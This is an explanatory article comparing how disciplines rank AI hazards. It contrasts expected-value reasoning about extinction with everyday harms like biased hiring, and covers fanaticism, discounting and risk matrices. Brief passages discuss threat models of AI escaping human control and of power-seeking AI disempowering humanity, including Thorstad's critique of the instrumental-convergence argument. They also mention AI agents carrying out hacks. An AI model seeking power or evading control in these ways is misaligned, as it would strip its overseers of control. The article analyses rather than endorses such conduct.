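# How different disciplines weigh rare catastrophes against frequent harms from AI

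## What does it mean to rank AI hazards?

Ranking AI hazards means putting possible sources of harm from artificial intelligence in order of importance, usually so that a government, company or research funder can decide where to direct its limited money and attention first. Experts often rank the same hazards differently. Some put a catastrophe that has never happened at the top, while others put a harm that people suffer every day.

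An AI system that screens job applications could turn away qualified people every day. Someone could also start a pandemic with the help of AI, for example by using a language model to work out how to produce a pathogen. Which of these hazards deserves attention first?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen large language models as résumé screeners in an experiment, comparing their treatment of Black and White applicants across more than 24,000 paired postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, the gap favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023, or roughly 2,100 decisions in every 100,000. It favored Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024 and had vanished by 2026. The experiment did not measure how many people real employers turned away. The reversal also means that a daily harm can fall on different people from one model generation to the next.

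An AI-enabled pandemic has no past cases to count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years, and that several developers can no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risks in their own evaluations. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, finds substantial uncertainty about how far such capabilities raise the real-world risk, because producing a weapon still involves practical barriers. Any estimate for this hazard therefore depends on tests of models and a judgment about each step between a capable model and an outbreak.

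### Basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and harm is the loss itself, such as a death, an injury or a job that a qualified person did not get. Probability is how likely the harm is, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened.

"Risk" is a more troublesome word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives five common technical meanings. Lung cancer is a risk in the sense of an unwanted event, smoking in the sense of its cause, and a smoker's 50 percent chance of a shortened life in the sense of a probability. Many disciplines now use the word for the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. In decision theory, a choice "under risk" is one in which the probabilities are known. Two experts who name different harms as "the biggest AI risk" may therefore only seem to disagree, if one means the most likely harm and the other means the harm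 with the largest product of probability and severity.

That product is used to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the outcomes are losses, this sum is called the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10 million people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that hiring systems are certain to reject 200,000 qualified applicants in the same year. The expected loss is then 200,000 rejections.

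One of these results is in deaths and the other in wrongful rejections, so to rank them someone has to judge how many rejections are as bad as one death. If one death is as bad as 20 rejections, the hazards tie, and anyone who thinks a death is worse than that would put the pandemic first. If the pandemic's probability is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 100 deaths and the tie moves to 2,000 rejections per death. Many people would still put the pandemic first, but the answer is less obvious. These expected death tolls are averages, and in any given year the pandemic would kill either no one or ten million people.

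The probabilities in the example have different origins. An observed frequency comes from counting how often something has happened. A subjective probability is a number expressing how strongly a person believes an event will happen, whether or not there is frequency data behind it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned of a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, as Mekelberg reports in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*. That number is subjective because it cannot be obtained by counting past decades. Expert panels also produce subjective probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and caution that the resulting percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

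The difference between the two is one of degree, as the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches, a thousand times higher, and there were no large statistical trials to settle the matter. Frequencies also go out of date, so anyone who applied the 2023 hiring figures to a 2026 model would get the wrong answer.

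A catastrophe is a single event or process with very large losses, but how large varies from study to study. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or civilization-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. They compare their results with forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe within five years, while the tournament estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The panel's lower threshold explains at least part of this gap, which a reader who saw only the word "catastrophic" could easily mistake for pessimism.

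An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most catastrophes fall far short of it. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Such a pandemic would count as a catastrophe under the threshold used by Saeri and colleagues, but not under a threshold of 800 million deaths. It would kill about 1 percent of humanity at most, and the survivors could rebuild. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which is why expected-value reasoning can give it such a high priority.

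### Three methods and who uses them

Expected-value ranking orders hazards by expected loss. Researchers on catastrophic risk tend to use it, as do followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Catastrophe-averse ranking, common among safety engineers, gives more weight to one accident with many deaths than to many accidents with the same total number of deaths. Incident counting orders hazards by how often they have been recorded causing harm, for example in databases of AI incidents, and empirical social scientists lean towards it. With the invented figures above, if a death counts for more than 20 rejections, expected-value ranking puts the pandemic first and catastrophe-averse ranking puts it further ahead. Incident counting puts hiring first, because the pandemic's count is zero.

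These links between method and profession are fairly loose tendencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineering document, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, introduced expected loss into risk analysis as the meaning of "risk". Many engineers still use that definition. They also build bridges to bear two or three times the predicted load and place several barriers in a row, which protects against dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Social scientists study wars, financial crashes and industrial disasters, all of which are rare.

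One person may also use different methods for different hazards. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see nothing wrong with expected-utility calculations (which weight how good or bad each outcome is by its probability) in areas like pandemic preparedness, but they reject applying the same reasoning to extinction from AI.

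The name of a research field also doesn't settle which hazards its members rank highest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers in AI ethics with papers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The ethics papers dealt mainly with social effects such as algorithmic bias, while the safety papers were often distinguished by their techniques, such as methods for tracing what happens inside a model. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers, or 1.3 percent, addressed catastrophic risk, and that research on documented harms to Black people, in hiring and other areas, was mostly labeled as ethics. The 1.3 percent figure may leave out relevant work, because a paper on how users break a model's safeguards may matter a great deal for preventing a pandemic without mentioning one, and 37 percent of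 the safety papers were not framed around any harm. Publications are in any case weak evidence of how researchers rank hazards, since skills and funding also influence what they study.

### Why two rankings can differ

Two rankings of the same hazards can differ because they are based on different probabilities, relative weights for each harm, attitudes to risk, standards of evidence, time horizons or definitions of the hazard.

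Differences in probability are the easiest to see. Hubinger's estimate is 10 percent, while TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as a critic of overblown fears of an AI takeover. Two people with such different beliefs would rank extinction differently even if they cared about the same things.

A harm exchange rate is the amount of one harm that a person considers as bad as a given amount of another, like the 20 rejections per death above. Any survey that covers several kinds of harm needs such rates, even if they are left unstated. Saeri and colleagues placed 1 million deaths and $100 billion at the same threshold, or $100,000 per death. They concede that the anchors on their scale might not be equivalent.

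Risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and size. Two people may accept every figure in the pandemic example, yet one may regard a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten million deaths as worse than 10,000 certain deaths, while the other sees no difference.

Standards of evidence determine what support a claim needs before it can enter the ranking. Scientists mainly try to avoid false positives, which are reports of effects that do not exist. Practical decisions often reverse this priority. If an aircraft engine is suspected of having a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with a bad one. People who apply the scientific standard to AI will leave out hazards that people who apply the aviation standard include. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found a dispute of this type between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects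 AI to end in disaster, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Their disagreement had two independent sources. One was whether arguments for existential risk have testable content, and the other was whether Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would escape human control is coherent. Their different forecasts followed from these two disagreements. This is only one pair of debaters, but it shows that an argument about the future can start as an argument about what counts as evidence.

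If two hazards stay constant, their expected losses grow in proportion over time, so a longer time horizon does not change their order. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 0.5 percent chance of occurring within five years and about a 9.5 percent chance within a century. The longer view makes it seem far more serious, but hiring harms also accumulate over that century. The horizon matters when one hazard grows faster than the other as AI improves, or when the loss reaches people not yet born.

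A hazard's rank can depend on how it is defined, even when beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose AI raises the yearly probability of a deliberately caused pandemic that would kill 10 million people from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The AI hazard could be counted as all 10,000 expected deaths a year or only the 5,000 that AI adds. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as an amplifier of existing risks and object to treating its effect on biological risk as an "AI safety" problem. Categories can also overlap. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belonged under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

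In practice, several of these causes act at once, and a ranking alone seldom shows which ones. In the same survey, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The experts may have been weighing something that the severity scale missed. But the two rankings also come from somewhat different groups of people, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, while everyone could choose from all 24 when naming their top concerns.

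### The public dispute since 2023

The dispute over present and future harms sharpened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) replied that the letter focused on "hypothetical risks" and ignored worker exploitation, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter had cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In May, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged a focus on today's problems. Two weeks later, leading AI scientists and company heads signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for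 AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Nature editorial responded in June that doomsday talk fuels an arms race and benefits technology firms. Price thought this response reckless, because the worse a possible failure is, the lower its probability must be before it can be ignored. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wanted both kinds of harm discussed. The critics' main complaint is now called the "distraction argument", which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as the claim that a focus on unlikely existential risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that people already suffer.

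By late 2026 the argument had grown louder and positions had partly shifted. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger gave his 10 percent in response. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, countered that AI was already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made the situation worse. Several critics now grant that some AI catastrophes deserve far more preparation than they get. Narayanan and Kapoor say this about pandemics and large cyberattacks, and complain that hacks by AI agents over the summer drew far less coverage than one resignation. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mills interviewed in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), said on 2 November that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse",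 but that the subject was crowding out discussion of jobs and schools. LeCun most fears that a few actors will capture AI and use it to control what people read and hear, a danger that is neither extinction nor an everyday harm.

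## Why does expected-value reasoning put human extinction first?

Few losses could be as large as the death of everyone alive, but the expected loss also depends on how likely that is. If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people in a given year, the expected loss is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths. That is serious, but it would not top most lists of harms. Road accidents kill about 41,000 people a year in the United States alone, according to a figure cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Extinction would need a yearly probability of about 1 in 195,000 to match that toll in expected deaths.

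The claim that extinction outranks almost every other harm comes from counting people not yet born. If we count only people now alive, whether extinction comes first depends on how probable it is.

### Counting future generations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. If 1 percent survive, they may rebuild, and Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human civilization might still lie ahead.

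With today's population, a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction would add another 80 million. Parfit's judgment therefore depends on counting the people who would never be born and on assuming that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many such people there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With very advanced technology, each star might power 10^42 computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. That gives 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives about a century, humanity forgoes some 10^29 lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person,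 Bostrom also considered ten billion biological humans around each star, which would still mean more than 10^13 lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk the top priority, ahead of speeding up space settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of the whole future. If that future lasts a billion years, the gain is as large as that from avoiding a 10-million-year delay.

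The argument works even if humans never leave Earth. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) considers a scenario in which one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) later criticized this scenario. It gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives in expectation.

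On these assumptions, the expected loss from the one-in-a-million hazard is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. A faulty technology that killed a million people every year for a century would kill 100 million people, which equals the expected loss from a 1-in-100-million chance of extinction. Almost any harm that humanity can recover from would rank lower than extinction.

### What the argument assumes

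In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. This conclusion is highly sensitive to four ethical judgments that Beckstead makes: it is important that people exist in the future, each further period of human flourishing adds no less value than the one before, we should not discount future benefits, and we should maximize expected value even in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes.

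Bostrom thinks some of these assumptions can be loosened. For example, it is enough if one significant part of the future's value keeps adding up as more people live. But the argument also rests on the factual assumptions that humanity has a good chance of lasting a very long time, that the lives in that future would be worth living, and that somebody can change those odds now.

### A version without future generations

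Shulman and Thornley wanted to argue for preventing catastrophes in a way that voters could accept even if they care little about future generations. They object that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization.

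Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 of the world's 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

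They then consider a ten-year program against all three dangers that costs less than $400 billion and lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. To price those lives, they use the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, often around 1 in 10,000. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the program's cost.

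The weak point is the assumption that the program would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and accept that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher, but the estimate is a judgment that no trial has tested. On their conservative figures, the program breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little margin for error.

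Expected-value calculations have a firmer basis for pandemics than for AI. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which gives a rough frequency to work from. AI has no comparable record, and it accounts for only about $10 billion of the program's cost, so the calculation for the whole program is little help in deciding how much to spend on AI.

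In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who acts for all of humanity and weighs the growth that AI could bring against the chance that it causes extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to remove even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the most powerful AI if some risk always remained. This preference reverses only if the benefit people get from greater wealth has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Expected value includes gains as well as losses, so a person can rank extinction first among AI hazards and still think that developing AI is worth the risk.

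| Version | Whose lives count | What it has to assume | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | Everyone alive now | A death counts the same in a large disaster as in a small one | Extinction's rank depends on its probability |
| Future generations (Bostrom) | Everyone who could ever live | A long and good future, little or no discounting, full weight for tiny probabilities | Extinction outranks almost every harm that humanity can recover from |
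| Cost-benefit (Shulman and Thornley) | Americans, mostly those alive now | A program can cut the risk by about 0.06 points or more in a decade | Governments should spend much more on prevention |

### Why a larger hazard can be a worse investment

Where the next dollar should go depends on how much harm it would prevent, not just on the size of the hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extinction hazard has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year and that faulty medical software kills 500 people a year. Spending $10 million on the extinction hazard lowers its probability by a thousandth, which prevents 8 expected deaths. The same money pays for tests that catch a fifth of the software faults and prevent 100 deaths. The tests prevent more than 12 times as many deaths per dollar, even though the extinction hazard is 16 times larger.

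On Shulman and Thornley's figures, if $400 billion lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A US agency that values a life at $7 million or more would consider this an excellent price. But Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The catastrophe program would cost 16 times as much per life, or about three times as much if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's more hopeful guess.

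The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could spend $400 billion on bed nets at $5,000 per life, and the best parts of the program would cost less per life than the whole. It also leaves out future generations. But two people who agree on every probability could still fund different things if one compares the program with other government spending and the other compares it with the best available charity.

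### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Bostrom's totals are so large that they can outweigh almost any doubt. If a project has one chance in 10^15 of preventing extinction and 10^16 lives are at stake, it saves ten lives in expectation, so by expected value it ranks above a certain rescue of nine people.

Philosophers call this fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any sure gain and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other does research that has a tiny probability of allowing infinitely many happy minds to run on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. Expected value favors the research even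 if the probability is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition.

He defends the conclusion anyway, partly because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to a probability like 10^-15, but they don't show that multiplying probability by value gives the right answer for probabilities that small.

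The better defense is that every alternative has unpleasant consequences too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another day.

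Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of choice under risk must have one of three flaws. Under a "reckless" theory, one should give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Under a "timid" theory, it is sometimes permissible to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because its probability would drop slightly. If a theory avoids both flaws, then A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

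One way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. But then the more people have already lived well, the less value extra lives can add. Wilkinson points out that the ranking of our options can therefore depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to whether we should prevent a pandemic tomorrow. Beckstead and Thomas add that a limit is especially hard to believe in for bad outcomes, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because many others have suffered. Another option is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but this requires choosing a cutoff, and a slight change in probability that crosses it can reverse a decision.

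Another option is to give up on finding a rule that covers every case. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people may stop using when the values are so huge that it breaks. That seems sensible for the devil's later offers, but it leaves open how large a value has to be before the tool breaks. The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, described in *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that a person's preferences may be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

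In "Pascal's mugging", which Bostrom described in a 2009 article, a mugger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value as long as he promises something worth more than a trillion wallets. You could reply that larger promises are less believable, but this protects you only if your probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and it is hard to show that it always should. In practice, most people would also refuse because paying one mugger invites others.

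Critics of work on AI extinction sometimes compare it to Pascal's mugging. The comparison is apt if the only reason to take the hazard seriously is that nobody can prove its probability is zero, but not if someone gives independent reasons for a probability of, say, 5 percent.

### How long would humanity survive?

Thorstad instead disputes the number of lives at stake. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that more good lives make the world better and that we should maximize expected value.

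The 10^16 lives in Bostrom's scenario would exist only if humanity survived for a billion years. But a civilization that avoids one catastrophe still has to survive later ones. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect only 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries, or 4 billion lives at a billion per century. At a risk of 1 percent per century, the expected number of lives is about 100 billion, and at 0.1 percent it is about a trillion.

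Bostrom's reduction of one-millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for the present century, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today may be able to lower the risk in this century, but they have much less control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

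Thorstad applies these corrections to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its current level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favorable model, where the risk is between 0.5 and 2 percent per century, the program costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes instead that total extinction risk is 20 percent per century and that the program lowers risk only in the present century. If the biological risk is 2 percent, the program saves 10^12 × 0.01 × 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 1 billion years of life, where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century. The cost rises to $250 per year of life, or $1,000 if the biological risk is 0.5 percent. In the other two models, it ranges from $35,000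 to $3.1 million. His benchmark for the best global health programs is about $100.

The future population may also be smaller than Bostrom supposed. Birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in most developed countries, and Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which at most about 30 billion more people will be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. On that projection, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 30,000 future lives. Adding the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive brings the total to 38,000, close to the number of American road deaths in a single year. Thorstad acknowledges that projections over many centuries are very uncertain.

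The main reply is the Time of Perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because humanity learns to control its most dangerous technologies. If the risk fell to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one, the survivors could expect about 100,000 more centuries, and the total would again be enormous. The argument for giving extinction overwhelming priority then depends on a forecast about the distant future that is at least as hard to check as any probability of an AI catastrophe. Oddly, it also implies that pessimists who expect the danger to stay high should place less value on surviving this century, because another catastrophe will probably come soon.

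Reducing extinction risk still has a large value after Thorstad's corrections. With 10 billion people and a constant risk of 20 percent per century, his formula makes a one-point reduction in this century's risk worth 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 5 percent of a century of human life, or 500 million lives of a hundred years each. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) likewise found a simple model in which reducing the risk has a large but not overwhelming value. This seems the most reasonable conclusion for anyone who doubts that the danger will pass. They would still rank extinction high, but they would have to compare it with other hazards on cost and probability.

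### Discounting and people who do not yet exist

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. US agencies have used yearly rates between 2 and 7 percent, because money can earn a return in the meantime and because people prefer good things sooner. Even at 3 percent, the entire future of a world with a constant population is worth only about 33 times as much as its next year, even if it lasts forever.

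Most utilitarians reject discounting when lives are at stake. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today would outweigh more than 2 million deaths in 500 years, and it is hard to see why the date of a death should matter that much. Discounting because people may not be around to enjoy a benefit is easier to defend, but this restates Thorstad's point about background risk. A 20 percent chance of extinction per century has about the same effect as a discount rate of 0.2 percent a year. The cost-benefit version avoids most of this dispute because it still favors the program at a 7 percent discount rate.

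On a "person-affecting" view, an action is good or bad only because of its effects on particular people, so it isn't a loss if someone never exists. Extinction is then bad because it kills living people. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly 6 billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. He placed this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that someone with this view should treat existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

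He also noted that if there is even a 1 percent chance that people alive today will live to enjoy a vastly better future, their own stake in survival may be astronomical too. But they can enjoy that future only if the technology arrives before they die, so they have a reason to hurry. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many will die of old age while they wait, whereas counting every future life equally always allows choosing safety over speed. In AI policy, people with these two views could accept the same probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to slow development.

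### When the probabilities are not tiny

No sharp line separates a tiny probability from an ordinary one, but everyday decisions give a rough guide. Economists work out the value of a statistical life from people's willingness to pay for cuts of about 1 in 10,000 in their yearly risk of death. People already act on probabilities of that size or larger when they buy a smoke alarm or ask for higher pay in a dangerous job. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths among people now alive. At 1 in 1,000 it is 8 million, and at 5 percent it is 400 million. A person can think expected losses of this size warrant action without accepting a reckless theory or counting anyone not yet born.

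Many people who put AI catastrophe first claim probabilities in this range. They may be wrong, but their argument does not rely on a probability as small as one in 10^15. Ord gets 10 percent by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a figure above 10 percent by 2070, and Hubinger warned of a 10 percent chance over a single decade.

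The probabilities can still be tiny for a single donor. If $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a gift of $2,000 has about a 1 in 200 billion chance of making the difference. One vote in a national election or one person's contribution to a levee is also very unlikely to make the difference. If a thousand such gifts are worth making together, it would be strange to reject each one because it is small. It is better to judge the effort as a whole, and a government's effort could change the odds by more than a negligible amount.

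The remaining question is whether probabilities of several percent are justified. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments for them, that an AI with almost any goal would seek power because power is useful for so many goals. He replies that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical one establishes this.

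Part of his evidence is a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o rejected giving everyone tumors as a way to cure cancer faster. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act. The underlying objection is stronger, because the step from "power is useful" to "AI will take power from humanity" needs a separate argument. If objections like this lowered someone's estimate of extinction risk over the century from 10 percent to 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths among people now alive would fall from 800 million to 80,000, about two years of American road deaths. Only the argument from future generations could then justify putting extinction first.

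## Why do safety engineers give extra weight to large accidents?

A calculation of expected loss counts an explosion that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 car crashes that each kill one. Some safety engineers give the explosion more weight. For decades, the Dutch guideline for chemical plants held that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be a hundred times rarer, which amounts to counting each death in the larger accident ten times as much. Other engineers reject this extra weight, and some common engineering tools have no way to include it.

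### Severity classes and the risk matrix

Engineers often begin by sorting the possible results of a failure into severity classes. Military Standard 882C, a US Department of Defense standard, has four classes that run from negligible to catastrophic. A failure is catastrophic if it could cause a single death, so a fault that could kill one test pilot is in the same class as one that could destroy a city. Saeri and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths.

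A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of severity class and probability class. Engineers like it because it is quick to use. But according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, a matrix generally leaves out the combined effect of several possible events. A hundred faults could each get a low priority and still add up to a serious danger.

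A risk matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the boundary between two probability classes is 1 percent a year, and one severity class covers 10 to 100 deaths. Hazard A has a 0.9 percent chance each year of killing 90 people, an expected loss of 0.81 deaths a year. Hazard B has a 1.1 percent chance each year of killing 11 people, an expected loss of 0.12 deaths a year. Both are in the same severity class, but B is in the higher probability class and may get higher priority, even though A's expected loss is almost seven times as large. Aversion to large accidents cannot justify this order, because A would also kill more people.

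*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. They perform worst when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI hazards such as biased hiring and an AI-assisted pandemic fit this pattern fairly well. A matrix may be good enough for a first discussion of such hazards, but it is a poor way to decide which should take priority.

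### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

Engineers also need to know when a risk is low enough. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of jobs, electricity and other benefits, but expect the operator to keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also makes this idea of tolerable risk central to its decisions.

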